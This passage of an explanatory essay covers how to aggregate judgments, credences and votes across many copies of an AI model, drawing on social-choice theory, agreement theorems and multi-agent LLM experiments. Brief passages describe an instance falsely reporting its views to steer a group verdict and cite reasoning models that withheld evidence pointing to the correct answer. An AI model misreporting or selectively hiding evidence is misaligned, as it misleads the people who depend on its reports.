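- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of views, provided each instance is consistent and takes a position on every claim.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which instance holds which views.
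- **Systematicity:** the verdict on a claim depends only on which instances accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality:** the group takes a position on every claim, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

No rule meets all four conditions if at least two instances judge A, B, "A and B" and the negations of these claims.

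The three drug forecasts show why. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so claims with equal support must get the same verdict. "The trial succeeds", "the factory passes" and "the drug does not win approval" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because that means predicting approval for a drug with a failed trial and a failed inspection.

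For a larger odd number of instances, List and Pettit add pairs in which one instance accepts everything and the other rejects everything, which keeps the three counts equal. With an even number, they construct a case in which "A and B" and its negation have equal support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

Later theorems identify which sets of claims can produce contradictory majority votes. The key idea in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review by List (2009), is a minimally inconsistent set, meaning claims that can't all be true but could be if any one were dropped. Majority voting stays consistent as long as no such set contains more than two claims. For example, "approval this year" contradicts "no approval by the end of next year". Majorities can't accept both, because any two majorities share at least one instance, and a consistent instance never accepts both claims.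 But three majorities need not share an instance, so any minimally inconsistent set of three or more claims can produce a contradiction for some combination of views.

Majority voting on rankings has the same weakness. If three instances rank three drugs X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This is Condorcet's voting paradox from the 18th century, and List shows that it is a special case of the discursive dilemma.

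Other theorems cover weaker conditions. Dropping anonymity allows only dictatorship, a rule that always copies the same instance. Systematicity can instead be weakened to independence, which allows different voting thresholds for different claims but still ignores votes on other claims. If the logical connections between claims are dense enough, this also leaves only dictatorship, provided the rule respects unanimous views. The connections in the drug example aren't that dense, so another possible rule is to accept a claim if every instance accepts it and otherwise declare it false. This never produces a contradiction there, but it would predict a failed trial when two of the three instances expect success.

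### The ways out

A larger group makes it easier to compare the alternatives. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, by Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, uses a court of seven, which applies directly to the drug example. Three instances expect both conditions to hold, two expect only the trial to succeed, and two expect only the factory to pass. They vote 5–2 that the trial will succeed, 5–2 that the factory will pass, and 4–3 against approval.

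| Rule | Trial succeeds | Factory passes | Drug wins approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on every claim | yes | yes | no |
| Vote on premises only | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | no verdict | no verdict | no |
| Fixed order, approval first, then trial | yes | no | no |
| Consistent set closest to the votes | yes | yes | yes |
| More than two thirds needed | yes | yes | no verdict |

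Premise voting and conclusion voting give opposite answers. Premise voting decides the two conditions by majority and deduces approval or rejection from the results, ignoring what the instances concluded about approval. It can adopt a conclusion that every instance rejects. List and Pettit's example is a company whose workers will give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every condition wins 2–1, so premise voting approves it. Premise voting also requires agreement on which claims are the premises, and people often reason in both directions. Someone convinced that the drug will fail may infer that something is wrong with the factory.

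Conclusion voting avoids the contradiction by leaving out the reasons. That may suit an investor who only wants to know whether to buy, but a research report isn't much use without intermediate findings.

In fixed-order voting, the group takes the claims one at a time and follows the majority unless earlier verdicts settle the claim. The result is consistent, but it depends on the order, so whoever sets the order can control the findings. If the group votes on approval first and the trial second, it must conclude that the factory fails, but if it votes on the factory second, it must conclude that the trial fails.

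Another approach counts how many individual votes each consistent set of verdicts disagrees with, then picks the set with the fewest disagreements. With the seven instances, that set is "both conditions hold and the drug wins approval", which has 8. The two sets with one failed condition have 10 each, and the set with two failed conditions has 13. This rule treats all claims alike and needs no list of premises, but it often needs a tie-breaker. In the original example with three instances, three of the four consistent sets tie at 4 disagreements.

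All these rules except conclusion voting let votes on one claim affect the verdict on another, which makes strategic voting possible. Suppose the three original instances vote on premises, and instance 3, which expects the trial to fail, tries to prevent a prediction of approval. It can falsely report that it also expects the inspection to fail, and the group will then predict refusal. List reports that a rule is immune to such manipulation only if it satisfies independence and an extra vote for a claim never causes the group to reject it. A company has less reason to worry about this if its copies report honestly, but a variant fine-tuned towards some other goal might not.

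A group can also require more than a bare majority. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has three claims, a threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions, because any three groups of voters that large have a voter in common. With four claims, the threshold must be above three quarters, and for long arguments it approaches unanimity. These higher thresholds leave many questions undecided. In the table, the group accepts both conditions for approval but reaches no verdict on approval itself.

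The simplest solution is to adopt one instance's whole view. This guarantees consistency if that instance is consistent, but it discards what the others found. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which one member decides only when the results of the votes conflict, and the rest can appeal.

Majority voting sometimes selects a single member's view anyway. Suppose five instances have read the same file and differ only in how much evidence they require to accept a claim. If we order them from most to least strict, the supporters of each claim are all at one end. The majority view then matches the middle instance's view on every claim, so it is consistent. We have no reason to expect such an ordering among instances that have read different files.

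### Which procedure is right more often?

If the drug will be either approved or refused, we can ask which procedure better predicts the outcome. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, answer this with a model in which each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, and all errors are independent. The two premises are also independent and equally likely to be true. If voters are right about each premise 60% of the time, the formulas give the following chances of a correct conclusion.

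| Probability that each premise is true | 3 voters, premises | 3 voters, conclusion | 101 voters, premises | 101 voters, conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

Conclusion voting does better in small groups of weak voters when the conclusion is probably false, because it leans towards refusal and a voter who is wrong about both premises can still reach the right answer. This advantage isn't impressive. If each premise has a 0.3 chance of being true, approval has only a 0.09 chance of being correct, so always predicting refusal would be right 91% of the time.

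This lean becomes a serious problem in large groups. If both premises are true, a voter who is right 60% of the time about each has only a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of accepting both. Most voters will then reject a true conclusion, and adding voters makes that mistake more likely. Conclusion voting becomes reliable in large groups only if each voter's accuracy on each premise exceeds 0.707, the square root of one half. Hartmann and colleagues found that the closest-set rule needs 0.618, while premise voting needs only 0.5. Above about 0.75, the three procedures perform almost equally well, so the choice matters mainly for questions the voters find difficult.

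Premise voting has a clearer advantage when the reasons matter as well as the conclusion. If most voters get both premises right, there is a correct majority on each premise. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities can consist of different voters. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, objected that Bovens and Rabinowicz had compared premise voting with a weak alternative, which gave no answer unless more than half the voters shared one complete view. They replaced it with a rule that picks the most common complete view, and premise voting still tracked the truth better. Readers of a research report may rely on any of its findings, so this seems a stronger argument for premise voting than the results about conclusions alone.

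But premise voting treats a 2–1 vote and a 100–1 vote alike, so it isn't optimal. Hartmann and colleagues show that the best possible procedure uses the number of votes on each premise, the voters' accuracy and the prior. Once those are known, the votes on the conclusion add no information. If the original three instances have an accuracy of 0.6 and each premise has a prior of 0.5, a 2–1 vote gives a net lead of one vote, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and gives each premise a probability of 0.6. Approval then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the best prediction is refusal. With an accuracy of 0.8, each premise has a probability of 0.8 and approval has a probability of 0.64, so the best prediction is approval.

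A developer can estimate these accuracies from questions with known answers. The assumption that errors are independent is harder to satisfy, because copies of one model are likely to misread the same passage in the same way.

### What changes with probabilities

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36 are consistent, but rounding them to yes, yes and no brings back the contradiction. This can happen to a single instance as well as to a group. Reporting the probabilities instead avoids it.

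Linear pooling also keeps them coherent. Suppose the two instances from earlier give 0.3 and 0.8 to each of the two conditions for approval, and both think the conditions are independent. The first instance gives approval 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the second gives it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The averages are 0.55 for the trial, 0.55 for the factory and 0.365 for approval. These averages are coherent, but if the conditions were independent, approval would have a probability of 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. Under the pooled credences, learning that the trial succeeded raises the probability that the factory passes from 0.55 to 0.66, although both instances thought the trial had no bearing on the factory.

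The new connection makes sense if one instance is generally better informed than the other and nobody knows which. A successful trial then suggests trusting the optimistic instance, including on the factory. If the instances had separate reasons for disagreeing about each condition, the connection is just a by-product of the averaging.

The inconsistency arises because averages preserve sums but not products. It can also affect ordinary estimates, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out for both averages and medians. Suppose one instance forecasts a million patients paying $2,000 each, for revenue of $2 billion, and another forecasts three million paying $1,000 each, for $3 billion. The average forecasts are two million patients, a price of $1,500 and revenue of $2.5 billion, but two million patients paying $1,500 each would bring in $3 billion.

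Dietrich and List develop an alternative called premise-based opinion pooling. The group first pools its members' credences in the basic claims, then uses these and an estimate of how the basic claims are correlated to calculate its credences in the other claims. Here both instances put the correlation at zero, so the group's credence in approval is 0.30 and the conditions remain independent. If they had agreed on a correlation of 0.2, the credence in approval would be 0.35.

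When the premises are closely connected, this approach leads to linear pooling, by a theorem much like Dietrich and List's for pooling without premises. Its yes/no counterpart leads to dictatorship in the same case. The trial and the factory have no logical connection, so other rules remain open. If the instances had independent evidence and priors of 0.5, the company could multiply their odds to get 0.63 for each condition and 0.40 for approval.

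However, premise-based pooling can override agreement about a conclusion. Suppose one instance gives the trial a probability of 0.3 and the factory 0.8, and the other gives the reverse. Both put approval at 0.24, but pooling their premises gives 0.30. Dietrich and List suggest that such a consensus may be spurious, because the parties reach it for incompatible reasons. Their argument is persuasive here, but it depends on the trial and the factory being the right premises, and they acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies which claims are basic.

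### Merging opinions before writing the summary

Belief merging, a field of computer science, uses the closest-set rule to combine conflicting databases. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, applied it to film reviews. A language model recorded whether each critic liked each of seven aspects of a film, such as its plot, script and pacing. A formula found the set of verdicts closest to the critics' opinions, and averaged the sets if several tied. A second model then turned the verdicts into sentences and the sentences into a summary.

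The test used 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. In the main comparison, called Fusion-of-N, a model read all the reviews and reconciled them as it wrote. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10. The table gives the scores for covering the critics' opinions and for preserving the contrast between those opinions.

| Model writing the summary | Coverage, Fusion-of-N | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, Fusion-of-N | Contrast, merged first |
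| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first greatly improved the two LLaMA models' summaries, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5 noticeably worse at preserving contrast. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that explicit merging makes performance more stable across models, which is true of coverage. But some of the LLaMA models' original outputs weren't summaries; for one film, both models produced code or instructions for writing code. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving a weak model seven short verdicts instead of dozens of reviews.

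The experiment also provides little evidence about the discursive dilemma, because a film can have a good plot and a bad script without any contradiction. When no rule connects the claims and the formula adds up disagreements, the closest set is the majority view on each aspect. A 51–49 split then produces the same verdict as a 90–10 split, which may be why GPT-5 conveyed the critics' disagreements better when it read the reviews itself.

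## Should copies share their conclusions or their evidence?

Pooling and voting use one report from each instance, but instances can also talk to each other. The two that put the drug's chance of approval at 0.3 and 0.8 could exchange those numbers and revise them, or they could share what they had read. The numbers are much shorter than the evidence, and a well-known theorem seems to suggest that exchanging them is enough.

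### Why rational agents can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. People who trust each other make their credences common knowledge by telling them to each other.

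To prove this, suppose the two instances' credences of 0.3 and 0.8 were common knowledge. Some set of situations remains possible once each instance allows for what the other might think possible, what the other might think it thinks possible, and so on. The first instance's evidence divides this set into groups of situations that it can't tell apart. Its credence must be 0.3 in every group, or the 0.3 wouldn't be common knowledge, so the claim is true in 30% of the set, weighted by the prior. The second instance's evidence divides the same set into other groups, with a credence of 0.8 in each, so the claim must also be true in 80% of the set, which is a contradiction.

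Two instances can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely cases. Suppose the drug wins approval in cases 1 and 4. Instance A knows only whether the case is one of 1–2 or one of 3–4, and instance B knows only whether it is case 4. In case 1, A's credence in approval is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's credence. But B can't rule out case 3, where A wouldn't know whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1, so B can't be sure that A knows B's credence.

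A and B can resolve this disagreement by telling each other their probabilities. B's answer of 1/3 rules out case 4. If the truth were case 3, A would now be certain of refusal. But A repeats 1/2, so B can rule out case 3 and move to 1/2 as well.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement if the agents share a prior and each could have made only finitely many different observations. But they may repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that any finite list of numbers could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents, unless one agent claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one example, both agents say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. A system that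 ends the conversation when the numbers stop changing may therefore end it too early.

Ideal agents, at least, can reach agreement by exchanging little information. According to Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, two agents who want to agree to within ε, with high probability, need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits, up to a constant factor. Agreement to within 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 bits, however much the agents have read.

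### Do copies have a common prior?

Aumann took the common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. People never have exactly the same information, so the claim is hard to test on them. Copies of a model fit it much more closely, because identical weights given identical text produce nearly the same probabilities for the next token. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) proves a version of Aumann's theorem that suits copies well, because it replaces the common prior with the weaker requirement that agents have the same probabilities whenever they have the same information. Fine-tuned variants may fail even this requirement.

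The theorem also requires each agent's probabilities to be consistent with each other, and those of current models are not fully consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models on problems such as judging a report from a news source with a known track record. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability that the report was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probabilities that the report was true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The last three answers together imply a probability that the report was true, which should match the direct answer. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points near a probability of 0.5.

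Some of these gaps came from the wording of the question, so averaging over several wordings would shrink them. But four of the seven models had gaps that persisted across wordings. The models were almost perfect on synthetic problems that stated every number, but did worse when the evidence came in words such as "usually" or when the claim combined several linked parts. So two copies with the same file could disagree only because one answered directly and the other broke the question into steps.

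Models sometimes update in the wrong direction, which is a more serious problem for exchanging credences. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five somewhat older models by adding evidence that pointed one way. Depending on the model, the stated probability moved the wrong way in 27–47% of items. Aumann's theorem relies on listeners inferring the evidence behind a stated probability, and that inference breaks down if favourable evidence may have lowered the probability.

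*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible when common knowledge is slightly imperfect. But *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof has further unstated assumptions, including common knowledge that both agents update on the shared prior by the standard rule. Copies quite often don't update by that rule, so they can't know that they do, even though they can know that they have the same weights.

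### Agreeing without finding the answer

Even ideal agents can agree and still miss what their combined evidence shows. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two agents each see one fair random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the bits match. Whatever an agent sees, the other bit is equally likely to match or not, so the agent's credence in a match is 1/2. It would have said 1/2 in either case, so the other agent learns nothing from hearing it, no matter how many times they repeat the exchange. If either had shared its bit instead, the other would have known the answer.

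No pooling formula helps, because with a prior of 1/2, every such formula combines two credences of 1/2 into 1/2. Agents can also be confident and wrong. In a variant from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), each agent still sees one bit and estimates the probability that the two bits match, but both also see a coin toss. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. If the coin lands heads, both agents immediately report 0.9 and learn nothing from each other's reports. The bits differ in 10% of these cases, so both agents are wrong, even though sharing their bits would have revealed the answer.

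Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If one picks the probabilities at random, then with probability 1, exchanging credences leads to the same answer as exchanging evidence. A LessWrong review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, uses dice to explain why. Two people each roll a die and ask whether they rolled the same number. With fair dice, both say 1/6 forever. But if the dice are slightly uneven, so that the six faces have probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%, someone who rolls a six has a credence of 17.0%. No other roll would produce that credence, so stating it reveals the roll.

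For language models, though, the almost-fair dice are as bad as the fair ones, because a listener couldn't tell such small differences in credence from noise. The six credences in the dice example all lie within 0.6 percentage points of each other, while even the most consistent model in Potash's test missed its own implied probability by 1.5 points on average.

The answer depends on how the pieces of evidence fit together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarises a proof that agents who nearly agree are also nearly right if their evidence satisfies a strong form of substitutability. Roughly, this means that each piece of evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other, as is often true of two favourable trials of the same drug. The two bits are the opposite, because each is useless alone but decisive when combined with the other.

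Collina and colleagues reach a similar condition without assuming a common prior. In their protocol, two parties exchange only predictions over many cases and learn from the outcomes. They end up predicting as well as the best model in a chosen class that could see both parties' data. The guarantee requires that whenever such a model can beat a constant guess, some model that sees only one party's data can too, which isn't true for the two bits.

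### What a number leaves out

It is also hard to tell from a credence how much evidence lies behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If one instance reports 2/3 and another reports 1/3, the answer they should reach together depends on how many tosses each has seen. If each has seen four, their combined evidence supports 1/2. If the first has seen one and the second four, it supports 3/7, or about 0.43.

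A credence also doesn't show whether two instances used the same evidence, as with the two reports of 0.8 earlier. The LessWrong review works out the best that agents can do without knowing this. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen at random. Both see heads and become 90% confident that the coin favours heads. The right answer is 99% if they saw different tosses and 90% if they saw the same one, but if they exchange only their credences, they end up at 94% in both cases.

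Arguments can overlap too. Suppose two instances argue that the drug will win approval, and both rely on a leaked memo that has a 0.8 chance of being genuine. The first also needs the memo's author to know the regulator's plans, which has a chance of 0.5, so its argument holds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second also needs the trial result in the memo to meet the regulator's standard, which has a chance of 0.75, so its argument holds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Tammet and colleagues give a formula for the probability that at least one of two such arguments holds:

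c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s

Here c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of the two arguments, and s is the probability of the premise they share. (If they share several premises, s is the product of their probabilities.) The formula adds the probabilities of the two arguments and subtracts the chance that both hold. Multiplying c₁ by c₂ would count the memo twice, and dividing by s corrects this. The result is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. An observer who thought the arguments were independent would get 0.76, and one who thought the second contained all of the first would get 0.6. The formula assumes that the separate premises are independent. It gives the probability that at least one argument holds, so the chance of approval could be higher if the drug might succeed for some other reason.

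With three arguments, the instances need a record of which premises each argument used. Tammet and colleagues give an example in which each argument has three premises and every premise has a probability of 0.85. The first and second arguments share one premise, and the second and third share a different one. The chance that at least one argument holds is 0.898. Combining the first two into a single number, and then combining that number with the third, gives 0.832, because the number doesn't record which premises went into it. Ignoring the second overlap gives 0.917. Knowing only how many premises are shared isn't enough either. In another of their examples, an estimate based on that count gave 0.74 when the right answer was 0.66.

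Copies of a model also share everything they learned in training, which won't appear among their listed premises. The prior-corrected product partly accounts for this overlap by counting their common prior only once.

### Do models share what only they know?

Social psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s. In a "hidden profile" task, everyone in a group gets shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also gets private facts that reveal the right answer when the group pools them. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

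*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. As with the two bits, neither fact is much use alone, but together they rule out the bridge to West City. Two more private facts rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

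Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and GPT-4.1 groups 23.3%, even though GPT-4.1 did better than people when given all the facts.

Li and colleagues then changed how the agents shared information in 18 of the tasks.

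| How the agents shared | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion, with one agent summarizing each round | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 93% | 98% |

In each round of the structured exchange, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents weighed the evidence and voted. The last row suggests that the models could combine these facts well once they had them. Asking agents for the facts works less well than having software attach them. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy on three tasks rose only to 47%, compared with 73% for one agent that had all the information.

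These models date from 2025, but a newer one had the same difficulty. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) ran the HiddenBench discussions with two small open models and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A text search of the messages found the private facts stated in full in 0%, 2.4% and 1.7% of cases, respectively, though it would have missed paraphrases. The groups voted correctly 24–32% of the time, while the same models were right 62–90% of the time when given every fact. A fresh instance that read the whole discussion chose correctly less often than one that read none of it, because the discussion mostly repeated the misleading facts.

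The low scores partly reflect how researchers design these tasks. In everyday work, the facts that everyone has usually point towards the right answer, so a team of copies won't normally fail 70% of the time. But the experiments show that open discussion doesn't reliably bring out a decisive fact that only one copy has.

Models with stronger reasoning can still share evidence selectively. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a hidden-profile task where each agent could reveal at most one private clue per round. Reasoning models tended to reveal clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the correct one. They used shared evidence better than the older GPT-4o-mini did, but their groups less often shared enough of it to settle the question. A listener who treats such clues as a fair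 sample of the speaker's evidence will become too confident in the speaker's view.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested larger tasks, where agents gathered information from each other but failed to combine it. Two agents with half the input each performed 15–49% worse than one agent with all of it, and teams of 50 performed 80–100% worse on the harder tasks. HiddenBench involves only a few short facts, which may be why its agents did well once they had them all. If one instance can read all the evidence, giving it everything seems better than holding a discussion.

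### The costs of sharing everything

Often there is too much evidence to share all of it. If 100 instances have each read 20,000 tokens, they have read 2 million between them. Having every instance read everything would mean reading 200 million tokens in total, which would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work. So someone has to choose what to pass on.

Imel and colleagues used a second set of tasks to test ways of choosing which facts to pass on, varying whether the helpful and misleading facts were shared or private. The final reader received a selection at most 60% as long as the full set of facts. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned worked no better on average than choosing at random. The small model Qwen2.5-7B got 64% right either way. Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision raised its score to 73%, the same as giving it every fact. But when the helpful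 facts were private and the misleading ones shared, selecting by relevance scored 20–32 percentage points lower than keeping the least-mentioned facts, because misleading facts are relevant too. Accuracy depended on the balance of the facts kept, so a summary that keeps only one side of a question can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Sharing evidence can also bring back double counting. In the same experiment, each fact came with a list of the agents who had stated it. The models gave more weight to the shared facts, which had longer lists, even though the extra names added no evidence because the experimenters had given those facts to every agent. Removing the lists raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97% when the helpful facts were private, but made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate when the helpful facts were shared. A team of copies could avoid the problem by listing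 each fact once with its original source, and counting a second mention only if it comes from a separate source.

Errors and deliberate manipulation spread more easily when instances share evidence than when they share only credences. Suppose five instances put the probability of approval at 0.3, and one then finds a forged trial report that seems to multiply the odds by 10, raising its credence to 0.81. Sharing only credences would raise the group's average to 0.40, while sharing the report would bring every instance to 0.81 if they all believed it. Text written to give instructions to AI models is a greater danger, since it could change what every instance does as well as what it believes.

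However, an instance can check the report only if it sees the report itself, rather than just a credence of 0.81. It would also help for each instance to record its credence before reading the others' evidence, because a company could then see that one document had changed all five instances' credences. If the report turns out to be forged, a company that recorded which conclusions relied on it can remove it and recalculate them.

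## How much is agreement among many copies worth?

When 90 of 100 copies predict that the drug will win approval, the classic argument for believing them is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a yes/no question on which each voter is independently right with the same probability p. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above 0.5 and falls if p is below 0.5.

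This is because two voters who join an odd-numbered group can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote. They correct the result if the wrong answer leads and both of them are right, and they spoil it if the right answer leads and both are wrong. Correcting it is p/(1 − p) times as likely as spoiling it, so the new voters help whenever p is above 0.5.

If each voter is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 81% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong less than twice in a million questions. Copies of one model tend to be wrong on the same questions, so these figures don't apply to them.

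### The effective number of copies

Error correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes are no guide to another's, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question when there are n voters:

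variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies, which is how many independent voters would produce an equally steady vote share:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 copies with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. The table shows that extra copies soon stop mattering.

| Copies | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
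| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many copies a company runs, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

### Why random sampling doesn't rescue the vote

Copies with the same context still draw their tokens separately, so their errors on any one question are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem requires this independence, but it also requires each copy to be right more than half the time on that question. Good average accuracy across many questions doesn't guarantee this.

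Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on 70% of yes/no questions, and 30% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. A vote among unlimited copies is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so it scores 70%. Smaller votes score slightly higher than one copy, at 74.5% for three copies and 72.9% for nine, because they gain more correct answers in the first group than they lose in the second.

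Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that this holds generally. As more copies vote, accuracy approaches the share of questions that a single copy gets right more than half the time, plus half the share that it gets right exactly half the time. In this example, Liu's formula gives a correlation of 0.375 between copies, so the effective number of copies can't exceed 2.7. Even that overstates the value of voting, because a large enough vote does worse here than a single copy.

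The wrong answers also look almost certain to be right. On a hard question, about 700 of 1,000 copies choose the wrong answer. An observer who assumed that the copies made independent errors and were each right 72% of the time would multiply the odds by 0.72/0.28 ≈ 2.6 for each of the 400 votes in the majority's lead, giving odds of more than 10¹⁶⁰ to one in favour of the wrong answer. An observer who knew about the two kinds of question would favour the minority's answer, because a 70–30 split occurs only when the minority is right.

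In practice, voting can reinforce mistakes. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small, older models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. Agreement was a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

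Liu offers a low-compute way to check whether a vote will help. A developer asks a model a set of yes/no questions, each one twice, and compares its answers with the correct ones. If the model gets one right and one wrong more than twice as often as it gets both wrong, a vote of three will beat a single answer on average.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company could instead poll models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checked how much this helps by comparing the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found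 an even higher rate on legal questions, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Other researchers measured correlations from which we can calculate an effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and measured their errors in powers of ten.

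| Study | Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 from one model | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Kohli | 9 from different models | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Spiro | 3 from different models | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 from different models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some studies score answers as right or wrong and others measure the size of the error. Spiro's correlation also includes error that no forecaster could avoid. If two perfect forecasters both give a probability of 0.7 to an event that doesn't happen, they share an error of 0.7. Human forecasters also share this unavoidable error, but Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1–0.3 for them.

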